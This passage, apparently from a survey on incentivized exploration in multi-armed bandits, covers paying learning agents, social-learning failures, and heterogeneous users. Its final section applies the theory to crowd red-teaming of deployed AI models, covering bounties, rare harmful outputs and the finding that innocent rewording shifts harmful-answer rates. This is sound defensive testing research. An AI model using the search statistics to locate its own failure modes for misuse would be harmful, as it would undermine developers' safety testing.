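The simulation doesn't confirm the proven bound, though, because the simulated principal was less cautious than the one in the theorem. Its margins of error left out the log-log term, which is the part of the bound that more agents can't reduce. The simulation does agree with the calculation from first tries, which also suggests that payments can disappear even when the gap-ratio condition isn't met. The agents were also programs that stayed for the whole horizon, whereas *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) finds that exploration typically fails among users who stay briefly and share results.

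### Paying one agent who is still learning

Learning from experience does not by itself produce free exploration. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies an agent that keeps a running average of the rewards from each arm and always picks the arm with the highest sum of average reward and offered bonus. This agent updates its averages after every pull, but it never picks an arm in order to learn about it.

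In their example of how badly this can go, one arm succeeds 10% of the time and the other 90%, and the agent starts with an estimate of zero for both. The principal pays for one pull of the worse arm, which happens to succeed. The agent's average for that arm is now 1, and it will stay above zero however often the arm fails later, while the estimate for the untried better arm remains zero. Unless the principal offers a large enough bonus, the agent uses the worse arm forever.

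The principal in this model has less information than the one in Shi and colleagues' model. It sees which arm the agent pulls and gets its own reward from that pull, but it can't see the agent's reward. It doesn't know the agent's average rewards, so it can't calculate the difference a bonus has to make up.

The principal can search for the lowest bonus that will work. It first offers a bonus halfway between the lowest and highest possible values, then lowers the offer if the agent accepts and raises it if the agent refuses. With 100,000 rounds, a search takes at most 34 of them. Each pull during the search can change the agent's averages, and so can change the lowest bonus that works. The principal therefore sometimes repeats the last offer that worked. If the agent now refuses it, that bonus has risen, and the principal ends the search and adds a safety margin.

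The price moves most when the agent has tried some arm only a few times, because the third result can shift an arm's average by as much as a third, while the thousandth barely shifts it. Standard algorithms for finding the best arm stop pulling an arm once they have ruled it out. Liu and Ratliff's principal keeps paying for a moderate number of pulls of such arms to steady the agent's estimates of them, since changes in those estimates would otherwise keep changing the price of the good arms.

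The principal also needs a way to compare arms without seeing the agent's rewards. It should steer the agent towards the arm with the highest total value to the two of them, because an arm that the agent likes needs a smaller bonus. The principal therefore includes its own estimate of each remaining arm's value in the bonus it offers for that arm. The agent adds its private average reward for each arm to the bonus and picks the arm with the highest sum, so the principal can infer from its choice which arm has the highest combined value.

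Liu and Ratliff measure the principal's loss relative to a principal who always knows the lowest bonus that will work. Apart from logarithmic factors, the loss grows like √(KT), and no algorithm can do better in general. They then let the agent occasionally ignore the bonuses and pull any arm, with a probability that falls roughly like 1/√t. This weakens the guarantee, and the loss may grow like T^(2/3). For T = 100,000 rounds, leaving out the other factors, the bound rises from about 320 to about 2,150.

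The agent's exploration thus makes the job harder for Liu and Ratliff's principal, whereas it saves money for the principal in Shi and colleagues' model. When the agent ignores an offer, Liu and Ratliff's principal can't tell whether the bonus was too low or the agent was exploring, so it has to repeat each search and comparison several times to avoid being misled. Liu and Ratliff leave open whether a better algorithm could bring the loss back down to about √T.

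## Does free exploration survive when users stay briefly and share results?

The agents in Shi and colleagues' model stay for the whole horizon and never see one another's results. Many people use an AI model only briefly and do see what others have found. Someone may try three prompts to get a decent CV, tell others which one worked, and not do anything similar for months. Banihashem and colleagues cite this kind of use as a motivation for their model, in which exploration typically fails even though every user has some reason to explore.

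The model has two arms, each with a fixed but unknown success rate. Agents arrive one after another, and each makes m choices in a row before leaving. A new agent sees all earlier results, starts from the same prior as everyone else, and makes the best possible plan for its m choices given that information. Each try takes a little time or effort. An agent can also skip a turn, which takes no effort and earns nothing. Someone who comes back much later counts as a new agent, on the assumption that people plan within a burst of activity but not across bursts.

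Agents may want different things from their m tries. Someone generating a picture may need only one good result, someone with many similar jobs cares about the total, and a driver using an autopilot cares most about the worst outcome. The main theorem covers all three goals, as well as any other for which the order of the results doesn't matter and an extra success never hurts.

### What a few choices are worth

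With m = 1, the agents are myopic. Such agents can drop the better arm after trying it, or never try it at all. Suppose one method works 80% of the time and another 60%, and the crowd has seen one result from each. There is a 12% chance that the better method failed and the worse one succeeded. If people then go by average results, they use the worse method forever, because its average stays above zero while the better method's stays at zero. Banihashem and colleagues review earlier proofs that such failures remain a substantial risk even when the crowd starts with many results. The risk also remains when agents are modestly optimistic or pessimistic.

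An agent that chooses at least twice can use what it learns from its first choice. Whether that makes it explore depends on its beliefs about the success rate, which the model represents as Beta(a, b). The expected success rate is a/(a + b), each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. Under Beta(1, 1), every success rate is equally likely.

Suppose an agent chooses twice between a familiar method, with belief Beta(3, 2) and an expected success rate of 60%, and a new one, with belief Beta(1, 1) and an expected rate of 50%. The agent wants as many successes as possible. Trying takes the same effort under both plans below, so we can ignore it.

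- If the agent starts with the familiar method, the first try is worth 0.60. A success raises that method's expected rate to 67%, and a failure lowers it to 50%, level with the new method. The second try is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.60, and the total is 1.20.
- If the agent starts with the new method, the first try is worth 0.50. After a success the agent stays with it, at 67%, and after a failure it goes back to the familiar method, at 60%. The second try is worth 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.63, and the total is 1.13.

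Exploring improves the second choice by 0.03 but worsens the first by 0.10, so even an agent who values learning starts with the familiar method.

An agent with more choices to make has more reason to explore. Suppose the familiar method has such a long record that one more result hardly changes its expected success rate. An agent with one choice then tries the new method only if the familiar one works less than 50% of the time. The threshold rises to 55.6% for two choices, 59.1% for three and 61.6% for four. If the familiar method works 60% of the time, only an agent with at least four choices tries the new one. That agent's results then go into the shared record, where a few early failures can deter all later agents from trying the new method.

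### How the crowd loses the better arm

Banihashem and colleagues prove that this can happen for any fixed m if the cost of a try is small enough. With positive probability, the arm that looks worse at the start is better by a definite margin, yet the agents pull it only a limited number of times, however many of them arrive.

The proof requires knowing when no agent will start with arm 2. An agent may sensibly choose the arm that looks worse, so it isn't enough for arm 2 to look worse. For example, suppose an agent has two tries and needs both to succeed, and its beliefs are Beta(2, 9) for one arm and Beta(1, 5) for the other. The first arm has the higher expected success rate, 18% against 17%. But the second belief rests on less evidence, so one success would raise its expected rate more. As a result, the chance of two successes in a row is 1 in 21 with the second arm and 1 in 22 with the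 first.

The proof therefore uses an optimistic belief, the one an agent would hold about arm 2 after m − 1 imagined successes in a row. If even this belief is lower than the current belief about arm 1, no agent starts with arm 2. Information is useful to an agent only if it can change a later choice, and here a success with arm 2 would not make the agent choose it again, so the agent would do better to start with arm 1. Banihashem and colleagues prove this by induction on the number of choices left, using the small cost to rule out some plans that involve skipping.

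Bad luck at the start is enough to cause this situation. In the example with two choices, if the first two tries of the new method fail, no matter who makes them, the belief about it becomes Beta(1, 3), with a mean of 25%. Even a success on the next try would raise that only to 40%. As long as the familiar method's expected rate stays above 40%, nobody tries the new one again, so the belief about it stays at 25% and every newcomer starts with it.

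If the true success rates are 60% for the familiar method and 80% for the new one, the new method fails on its first two tries 4% of the time. There is at least an 81% chance that the familiar method's expected success rate always stays above 40%. Both happen in at least 3% of cases, and the crowd then tries the better method no more than twice. The true share is higher because the familiar method sometimes does so well that nobody tries the new one.

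Each choice in these cases loses 0.2 successes on average. Across all cases, the expected loss is more than 6,000 successes over a million choices and more than 12,000 over two million, so regret grows linearly. By the Lai–Robbins formula, a single good learner facing the same two methods would lose about 26 successes over a million choices.

A developer looking for failures loses information as well. If the crowd drops a method after two failures, the developer has both on record but can't tell whether the method fails 20% of the time or 90%.

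### How much the theorem proves

The theorem shows that failure is possible for every prior the model allows, but the probability of failure it guarantees shrinks exponentially as m grows. With a Beta(1, 1) belief about the new method, the proof relies on the method failing its first m trials. A method that works 80% of the time does this 4% of the time when m = 2, but only about once in ten million when m = 10. The real failure rate may fall much more slowly, since the crowd can also go wrong in other ways, but Banihashem and colleagues leave open whether it does. They argue that small values of m are realistic because people often try only a few prompts or products. For someone who makes fifty related choices in one sitting, the theorem gives little reason to expect failure in practice.

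Most of the results are for two arms. An extension allows more, but only if two of them look much better than all the others from the start. The results also depend on full sharing, although agents need to see only the number of tries and the average result for each arm. Nobody yet understands what happens when agents see only part of the history, even for m = 1.

The small effort each try takes also matters. Suppose tries take no effort, agents can't skip, and each cares only about its best result. An agent who succeeds on the first try is then indifferent about the second, and if it picks an arm at random, the crowd keeps exploring forever. Real users would more likely stop once they had what they wanted. For m = 2, Banihashem and colleagues prove that exploration fails again, even when tries take no effort, if agents can skip and do so whenever they are indifferent.

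They conclude that somebody outside the crowd has to drive some exploration, even when users do some themselves. That follows if the sponsor wants a guarantee. How much outside exploration a particular crowd needs depends on the failure rate, which the theorem leaves largely undetermined.

### People who stay but watch one another

Longer stays don't solve the problem if people can wait for others to explore. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) models agents who all face the same bandit problem and learn from one another's tries. Information is then a public good, and each agent would like the others to do the experimenting. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing force, which they called the encouragement effect. An agent has a reason to experiment sooner if doing so may lead others to experiment later, because it will benefit from their results too.

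In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) analysed a version simple enough to give exact formulas. A safe arm yields s per unit of time. A risky arm is either good for everyone or bad for everyone. A bad one yields nothing, while a good one yields lump sums at random times that average more than s per unit of time. The first lump sum proves that the risky arm is good. The longer the players go without one, the more pessimistic they become, and eventually they give up on the risky arm. Keller and colleagues compare this to health authorities in different places trying a new drug and following one another's results.

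If N players cooperated, they would give up when the probability that the risky arm is good had fallen to

μs / ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs).

Here g is the average payment per unit of time from a good risky arm, and μ, which measures impatience, is the players' discount rate divided by the rate at which a good arm produces payments. A larger N lowers this probability, so a cooperating group searches for longer.

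By contrast, when self-interested players all follow the same strategy in equilibrium, they stop trying the risky arm at the same belief as a single player would, however many of them there are. The same is true when players take turns, as long as they swap roles only a finite number of times. The table illustrates this for g = 2s, μ = 1, and an initial belief that the risky arm has a 50% chance of being good.

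| Players | Belief at which a cooperating group gives up | Chance that it abandons a good arm | Belief at which self-interested players give up | Chance that they abandon a good arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 8% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 33% | 50% |

Adding self-interested players therefore doesn't increase total exploration. Near the point where the group should stop, a player who experiments bears the full cost of each try but shares the benefit with everyone. The encouragement effect can't make up for this here, because only a payment would get others to experiment, and after a payment the player who experimented has nothing left to learn. Keller and colleagues expect the effect to return in versions of the model where one success is not conclusive.

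*Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), which studies players who give future payoffs full weight, also finds no encouragement effect. It proves that the beliefs at which players stop experimenting do not depend on the number of players. The players even free-ride on background information, experimenting less because some news will arrive anyway.

Keller and colleagues show that, in theory, players can limit free-riding by taking ever shorter turns at experimenting. They can come close to the cooperative amount of experimentation this way, though they get there too slowly. Thousands of strangers using the same product seem unlikely to keep up such an arrangement. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) reports a laboratory test of this kind of game, in which subjects' behaviour was consistent with strategic free-riding. Subjects also switched often between the arms, and some became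 "lonely pioneers" who experimented while others held back, so real groups are less orderly than the theory predicts.

### Can patient people fail to learn?

Banihashem and colleagues contrast their result with this older literature, where they say learning failures cannot happen, essentially because each long-lived agent could eventually find the best arm alone. The original papers don't support this. In the table, a single player who lives forever abandons a good arm half the time. Keller and colleagues say that players sometimes switch to the safe arm even though the risky one is better. They call this a familiar property, known from Michael Rothschild's 1974 work for one agent and from Bolton and Harris for several.

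A player could always learn the truth by carrying on, but one who discounts the future will at some point decide it isn't worth the wait. More patient players abandon a good arm less often. If μ falls from 1 to 0.01 in the example, a single player gives up only at a belief of 1% and abandons a good arm about 1% of the time. This matches the result for 100 cooperating players, because the formula depends on N and μ only through the ratio N/μ. The remark is therefore nearly right for extremely patient agents, but a long stay alone doesn't guarantee learning.

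### Why the free-pull theorem reaches a different result

Shi and colleagues prove that a crowd of learners can make exploration nearly free. The three models describe different crowds, so all three results can be true even though the other two seem to contradict this one.

| | Shi and colleagues | Banihashem and colleagues | Keller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | The whole horizon | m choices | Forever, with discounting |
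| Whose results an agent sees | Its own | Everyone's so far | Everyone's |
| Arms | Each agent has its own rewards | The same for all | The same for all |
| How agents choose | A rule with low regret on any set of arms | Best plan given their beliefs | Best strategy given their beliefs and the other players |
| Exploration without payment | Every agent keeps returning to every arm | Can stop for good | Stops too early |

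The way agents choose explains much of the difference. Under the low-regret rules in Shi and colleagues' model, an agent never abandons an arm for good. An agent who acts on its beliefs can, because its opinion of an arm doesn't change while the arm goes unused. If brief users with a shared history all followed UCB scores, the crowd would behave like one long-lived UCB learner and would not get stuck. But some users would have to accept worse results for the benefit of later ones, which self-interested people have no reason to do.

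Free-riding also requires that one person's result can substitute for another's, as it can when each arm has the same average reward for everyone. In the free-pull model, each agent has its own average rewards, so it could not learn everything it needs by watching someone else.

For a large crowd, though, the most important difference may be whether people see one another's results. If ten of Keller and colleagues' players work in isolation, each starting with the same even-odds belief, each abandons a good arm half the time, but the chance that all ten do so is about one in a thousand. If the same ten watch one another, that chance is one in two. A principal who sees everything would learn far more from the isolated players, even though they are just as impatient. Hiding only part of the information can also help. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) proves that players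 in a game of this type experiment more when they see one another's choices but not the outcomes. One reason is that a player can then hide a lack of success, which keeps the other player trying.

Sharing results has the benefit of avoiding duplicated work. By the rough count for UCB, 1,000 separate agents would make about 541,000 pulls of an arm with a local gap of 0.2 over 50,000 rounds. If the arms were the same for everyone and the agents pooled their results like a single UCB learner, they would make only about 890 pulls in total, which would still be enough to measure the arm's success rate with a typical error of about two percentage points. Pooling would therefore do the principal little harm if the crowd kept exploring, but it does harm when a shared run of bad luck makes everyone stop at once.

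Hiding earlier results can restore exploration even among users who stay only briefly. Suppose the users with two choices in the earlier example no longer see those results. Each starts with the familiar method, which fails 40% of the time, and after a failure the two methods look equally good. If half of the users who fail then try the new method, 1,000 users produce about 200 tries of it, and an unlucky result discourages only the person who got it. But this works only if each user is unsure enough for one failure to change their choice. If they began with a Beta(30, 20) belief about the familiar method, its expected success rate would still be 60%, but a failure would lower it only to 59%, and none of the 1,000 would try the alternative.

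## What changes when users want different things or believe different things?

In the last example, the users with two choices all held the same belief about each method, and each method worked equally well for all of them. Real users may avoid a method because of their tastes, their priors or the results they have seen. One user has work that the method doesn't suit, a second has never tried it and doubts that it works, and a third tried it twice and saw it fail both times. A long record of other people's successes would persuade the second and third users to try it, but not the first.

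### Different tastes

When tastes vary enough, every arm is somebody's favourite and gets tried without pay. Chen, Frazier and Kempe (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users*, study myopic agents choosing among arms with several attributes, such as the speed and accuracy of a tool. Each pull gives a noisy reading of the arm's attributes, and later agents see the resulting estimates. Each agent weighs the attributes differently and picks the arm that seems best by its own weights. The principal knows how tastes are distributed but not the current agent's taste.

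Suppose half of all users want short summaries, the other half want complete ones, and there is one method for each. While the estimates are roughly right, both methods stay in use and the principal learns about both without paying anyone. But if the thorough method leaves out a lot on its first few tries, even the people it would suit avoid it, and its estimate stays too low. Chen and colleagues' algorithm pays users to try methods that have had few tries and that the next user would probably not choose unpaid. After enough paid tries, the people who like the method recognise it and use it without a bonus.

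The result requires each of the N arms to be the favourite of at least a fraction p of agents. Expected total payments are then at most on the order of N²e^(2/p), however many agents arrive. If tastes fall into separate types, the agents' total regret also stays bounded, unlike a single good learner's, because the people who check each arm are the ones who like it best.

But the bound is large. The shares of agents who favour each arm add up to one, so p can't exceed 1/N. With two arms, e^(2/p) is at least about 55, and with ten arms it is at least 485 million. Chen and colleagues replace this exponential with a polynomial in N and 1/p if the principal knows p or if tastes fall into separate types. If neither condition holds, the guarantee is too weak to be useful for more than a handful of arms.

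*Exploration for Free* (2023) describes a similar effect among cooperating learners. Each agent's reward is the arm's common value plus a personal preference that the agent knows. Agents can pull their own favourites at no loss, then subtract their preference from the reward to work out what the arm would be worth to others. Related work shows that variety among users can replace deliberate exploration, but Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, describe the assumptions behind this result as very strong. These assumptions include rewards that depend linearly on users' characteristics.

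In these models, one person's result is evidence about what others would get. Shi and colleagues don't assume this, so in their model, no matter how often an agent pulls its favourite arm, the results give no information about that arm's value to anyone else. Opposite tastes therefore made the principal's task harder in their two-agent simulation, although they would help the principal in Chen and colleagues' model.

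The middle arm in that simulation was nobody's favourite, so it does not meet Chen and colleagues' condition. Myopic agents who knew the true values would never pull it without a bonus of 0.42, and further evidence would not reduce that amount. The principal can save money by looking for the agent who loses least by pulling the arm. Someone who valued it at 0.80 and their own favourite at 0.85 would need a bonus of only 0.05.

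If a use of an AI model fails for nearly everyone, probably only people who enjoy making the model fail would have it as their favourite.

### Different values of money

Users also differ in how much they value a bonus. In the model of Han and colleagues, a user values a bonus of c at r × c, where r varies from person to person. If an arm looks 0.3 worse than the best one, a user with r = 2 needs a bonus of 0.15 to choose it, a user with r = 1 needs 0.30, and a user with r = 0.5 needs 0.60. No bonus can persuade a user with r = 0 to choose that arm. Han and colleagues give the example of a professional photographer, who may be much less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera for a discount.

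A principal who knew each user's r could get a pull from each of the first three users for 1.05 in total. To get the same three pulls while offering everyone the same bonus, it would pay 1.80. Usually the principal has partial information about r, for instance from a customer's past purchases. Han and colleagues show how to use such a signal to decide whom to pay. They measure success by the agents' total reward minus a fixed charge for each unit of payment, and prove that a less informative signal can never improve the best guarantee.

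Differences in r do not change what people do when nobody offers them a bonus. They therefore do not change the number of free pulls, only the cost of buying the rest.

### When the principal can't see who is who

Differences among users can also make results harder to interpret. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) studies a principal who uses recommendations to persuade people of different types. To put its main example into words, suppose a tool suits either lawyers or programmers, with equal chance, and half of its users belong to each profession. The people it suits get 3 from its standard mode and 4 from its new mode, while the others get 2 and 0. Before any results, everyone expects 2.5 from the standard mode and 2 from the new one, so they all start with the standard mode.

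If the principal knows that the first user is a lawyer, one result is enough to show which group the tool suits. A 3 means that it suits lawyers, and the principal can recommend the new mode to them from then on. If the principal can't see professions, it learns nothing from the result, because 3s and 2s are equally common whichever group the tool suits, so it has no information to persuade anyone to try the new mode.

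Bonuses would not solve this problem. A payment of 0.5 would get people to try the new mode, but 4s and 0s would again be equally common in both cases. The principal needs to know who got which result, so asking users for their profession would work better. A lawyer who returned would not need the principal's help, since a 3 on the first visit would be reason enough to try the new mode unpaid.

In this example, the principal would be better off with only lawyers, because a single result would then settle the question. But Immorlica and colleagues prove that if the principal can see people's types, adding new types never reduces what it can get people to explore, because it can treat the original types as before and let the newcomers do what looks best to them. The principal can eventually get just as much explored by asking people for their type afterwards, for example in a survey. This takes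 longer, by a factor equal to the number of types, because the principal has to guess each person's type in advance and discard the rounds in which it guessed wrong.

### Different priors

Now suppose users have the same tastes but different beliefs. A safe arm is worth 0.6 to everyone. An unknown arm has the same success rate for every user, but an optimist expects it to be 0.7, a moderate 0.5 and a pessimist 0.3. If they care only about the present choice, the optimist tries the unknown arm without a bonus, the moderate needs a bonus of 0.1 and the pessimist needs 0.3.

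A principal that could see these beliefs would pay a total of 0.4 for one pull from each user. If it can't see them and wants to be sure of all three pulls, it has to offer everyone 0.3, which costs 0.9. More than half of that is overpayment, including 0.3 for a pull the optimist would have made anyway. The principal could instead start at zero and raise its offer until each user accepts, but users who expected this would wait for a higher offer. If a single pull is enough, the principal should offer nothing and let the optimist go first.

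Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Incentivizing Exploration in Linear Bandits under Information Gap*, worked out what a principal can do when it can't calculate users' estimates. In their model, both sides see the same rewards, but users know more informative features of the arms and so predict rewards differently. The principal offers four times its own margin of error for the arm it wants pulled, which with high probability is enough to persuade the user. It makes this offer even if the user would have chosen the arm anyway.

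The margin shrinks as results come in, so total payments grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Wang and colleagues' payment bound is also proportional to the number of features the principal has to learn about. For example, users might describe 100 arms with five features while the principal can tell the arms apart only by number. The bound is then 20 times what it would be if the principal knew the features too.

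The optimist will try the unknown arm without a bonus only while still optimistic about it. Suppose the three users' beliefs about the arm are Beta(7, 3), Beta(5, 5) and Beta(3, 7), so each belief has the weight of ten results. The table shows the bonus each user needs as shared results come in.

| User | Before any results | After two failures | After 27 successes in 90 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
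| Optimist | none | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Pessimist | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Two failures are enough to end the free tries. After 90 results, the users nearly agree, and they all need a payment close to 0.3, the real difference between the arms, to try the unknown one. If that arm had worked 80% of the time, the same amount of evidence would have made them all prefer it. Shared evidence removes differences in belief, but users will then try the unknown arm without payment only if it is good enough.

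An optimist who sees only their own results also eventually stops trying the arm if it is worse than the safe one. They give up after an average of between 12 and 16 tries if the arm works 50% of the time, and after only four or five if it works 30% of the time.

Some people are habitually optimistic and stay that way after a few bad results. Banihashem and colleagues (2023) study myopic agents who see all earlier results and may estimate each arm's value as anything within a margin of error around its average. Optimists use the top of that range, so an arm with few results keeps looking attractive. If the margin is wide, a crowd with even a small share q of optimists gets stuck on the worse arm much less often. Waiting for them to arrive adds a loss proportional to 1/q, which doesn't grow with the size of the crowd. Pessimists don't help in any mixture, since a crowd of them fails about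 as often as a crowd that uses plain averages.

### Persuading people whose beliefs nobody knows

The version of hidden exploration described earlier requires the principal to know roughly what agents believe. Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth (2026) remove this requirement in *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration*. Agents may hold conflicting priors that the principal doesn't know, but they must be unsure of their place in the line of users.

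The method relies on swap regret, which is the extra reward a series of recommendations would have earned if the principal had replaced one arm with another throughout, for example by recommending A every time it recommended B. Suppose an algorithm recommends B to 300 users. B is better than A by 0.1 for 280 of them and worse by 0.5 for the other 20, whom the algorithm is using to explore. Following the advice gains 28 and loses 10, so replacing B with A would lower the average reward. A user who could be any of the 300 therefore does better to follow the advice, although one who knew they were among the 20 would refuse.

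If an algorithm has low swap regret on every sequence of rewards, users therefore gain little by ignoring its advice, whatever they believe about the arms. Users may know the time of day and roughly where they are in line. Ramalingam and colleagues give the example of a customer whose number is above 100,000 and who knows it only to within about 500.

The advice is only nearly worth following because no real algorithm has zero regret. The theorem guarantees that a user can't gain more than some amount ε by disobeying, provided everyone else obeys. If the arms' values don't change and the other error terms are small, ε is roughly

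r / (αΔ),

leaving out constant factors. Here r is the algorithm's average regret, and α is the probability that the user gives to the recommended arm being the best by at least a margin Δ. A user who gives an arm no chance of being best is beyond persuasion.

The guarantee is weak for users who strongly doubt the unknown arm. The pessimist with the Beta(3, 7) belief gives that arm only a 0.4% chance of beating the safe one by 0.1 or more. To guarantee that this person loses no more than 0.05 by obeying, the average regret would have to be about 0.00002. If average regret falls with the square root of the number of users, as is typical, reaching that level takes about two billion users. A bonus of 0.3 would get the pessimist to try the arm immediately.

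Ramalingam and colleagues also assume that users learn only from the principal. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) drop that assumption in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*. In one of their examples, arm 1 has a fixed reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Arm 2 has a 40% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives 0. The first agent chooses arm 1, and each later agent has an even chance of having seen all earlier results. The principal can't tell which agents have seen them.

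If arm 1 turns out to yield a reward above 0.4, informed agents will refuse arm 2. A principal that gives only advice every agent would follow can then never recommend arm 2. But it can explore if it accepts some refusals. It uses hidden exploration as before, and when an informed agent ignores a recommendation of arm 2, it repeats the recommendation to later agents until an uninformed one follows it, which doesn't take long because half of the agents are uninformed.

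If all agents see the history, no message can persuade them. In 60% of cases, arm 1's reward is above 0.4 and nobody tries arm 2, so the crowd misses a reward of 1 in 24% of all cases. Persuasion can still work if information leaks to some users, as long as others remain uninformed.

Chakarov and colleagues also consider agents who can't settle on one prior. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives nothing, but the agents have no idea which is which. A third arm gives 0.25 or 0.55, with equal chance. An agent can reasonably always choose the third arm, since either of the others might give nothing. If all agents do this and the third arm gives 0.25, no message can get them to find the arm that gives 0.5. The model has no payments, but once agents knew that the third arm gave 0.25, a single bonus of slightly more than 0.25 would make it worthwhile for one of them to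 try another arm, even if that arm gave nothing. That one try would show which arm gives 0.5.

### Different histories

People with the same tastes and priors can still disagree because they have seen different results. *Incentivizing Exploration with Returning Agents* (Ai and Xu, 2026) studies this problem in the Florida Everglades, where an agency coordinates a small pool of contractors to catch invasive Burmese pythons. Each contractor knows only the results of their own surveys, while the agency sees everyone's. The contractors' opinions change as they return for more surveys.

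Suppose a contractor has caught pythons on three of four surveys at site A and three of five at site B. The contractor prefers A because its average is 75%, compared with 60% at B. The agency's much longer record shows that the true rates are 50% at A and 60% at B. The agency must pay a bonus of 0.15 to send the contractor to B.

If the agency pays every time, the disagreement never ends, because the contractor stops visiting A and never learns that the early results there were lucky. Over 100 surveys, the bonuses come to about 15. If the agency waits instead, the contractor keeps going to A until their own record there falls below 60%, which takes 8 to 12 surveys on average, and then switches to B without a bonus. Waiting loses about one catch in total, because each survey at A yields 0.1 fewer catches than one at B.

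Waiting corrects an agent who overrates the arm they are using, but not one who underrates an arm they avoid. Suppose a contractor has caught pythons on half of many surveys at A and failed on both visits to B. If they went only by averages, they would stay at A indefinitely, so the agency would have to pay for a few visits to B or show them other people's results. A UCB agent would eventually return to B unprompted.

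Ai and Xu propose a policy that randomizes between waiting and paying, but their proof covers the simpler policy of always paying. They show that total payments under that simpler policy grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, and that disagreement between the principal's records and the agents' adds a term to the bound. This upper bound doesn't imply that another policy would pay less, and the improvement from waiting rests on two unproven conjectures. In simulations comparing the new policy with three others, its payments were much lower than those from always paying, and its regret was close to the best possible.

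### How long the free pulls last

Users with different tastes can keep pulling different arms for free indefinitely, because more evidence only confirms each user's reason for choosing their favourite. Users who are too optimistic about a bad arm also pull it for free, but they stop once they have enough evidence that it is bad. That early period may be the main source of free results for a principal who wants to study bad arms, and its length depends on whether users see one another's results.

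When 1,000 people with the optimist's Beta(7, 3) belief face an arm that works 30% of the time and each sees only their own results, they make between 4,000 and 5,300 tries in total on average before they have all gone back to the safe arm. If they share results, they make only four or five tries in total. The isolated users' tries are enough to measure the arm's success rate to within about a percentage point if the principal divides all successes by all tries. Averaging the users' individual success rates would underestimate that rate, because people stop after a run of failures.

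A principal who sees people avoiding an arm often can't tell whether they dislike it or are mistaken about it. Showing them the pooled record is an inexpensive way to find out. If the record is good, those who were mistaken will start using the arm, and only those who dislike it will still need a bonus. But if the record is bad, publishing it will also stop users who were too optimistic about the arm from trying it for free.

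## Do the theory's assumptions fit people testing a deployed AI model?

How much of the theory applies to red-teaming depends on what its terms correspond to when people use a deployed AI model. The closest matches are below.

| In the theory | When people use a deployed model |
|---|---|
| Arm | A kind of request, such as adding up an expense report |
| Pull | One request of that kind, with the model's answer |
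| Reward | What the answer is worth to the person who asked |
| Horizon | The number of requests that person makes before leaving, or before the model changes |
| Bonus | A payment for trying that kind of request, whatever the answer |
| Best arm on average | The kind of request that the model serves best across all users |

A failure can't be an arm, because users choose what to ask but don't control whether the model gets it wrong. An exact wording could be an arm, but then the number of arms would be practically endless and hardly anyone would pull the same one twice. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 red-teaming practitioners, 20 of whom described their work as exploring a vast space of possible prompts. They judged a set of prompts by how much of that space it covered, how varied it was, and how often the attacks worked.

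Bandit theory can handle infinitely many arms if similar arms have similar rewards, because the principal can then test one arm from each neighbourhood. In *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025) prove that a principal can get myopic agents to explore this way over T rounds by paying them at most about T^((d+1)/(d+2)) in total, where d is the number of dimensions along which arms differ. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound is 10,000 if d is 1 and 316,000 if d is 10. Requests to a language model surely differ along more than ten dimensions, so the bound for them would be even higher.

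Similar requests don't always get similar answers, either. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Finding no harmful answers with one wording is therefore weak evidence about similar wordings, and a developer needs more tries than the number of kinds of request would suggest.

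The developer has an easier task in one respect than the principal in Shi and colleagues' model. In that model, each agent has its own average rewards, so the principal needs results from all of them. A deployed AI model mostly fails in the same way for anyone who sends it the same request, so the developer can rely on results from a few people who try something often, even if millions of others never try it.

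With a bounty, unlike a bonus, the tester also bears the risk of working for nothing. Suppose a bounty pays $50,000 for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tries. Each try is then worth $5 on average, which just covers six minutes of work at $50 an hour. But a tester who spends 1,000 hours making 10,000 tries still has a 37% chance of finding nothing. Most people would want more than $5 a try to take that risk, so bounties for rare failures may have to be larger than the theory's bonuses would be.

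### Looking for rare failures

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tries of a suitable kind, the chance of seeing it at least once in n such tries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63% after 10,000 tries and 95% after about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of tries needed for a 95% chance is three divided by the failure rate.

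Tries of other kinds don't count. If one conversation in 1,000 includes a suitable try, the crowd needs 30 million conversations. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, at one conversation each per week, would produce that many in about four hours. If only one conversation in a billion does, the same users would need about 480 years. A crowd's interests can therefore matter far more than its size.

The failure rate also varies among requests of the same kind. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each p is the probability of failure on one request. They point out that the few riskiest requests often account for most of the total. Suppose 9,999 requests each fail once in a billion times and one fails once in 100. The average failure rate is about one in a million, but nearly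 all the risk comes from that one request, and a crowd that never sends it will see almost no failures.

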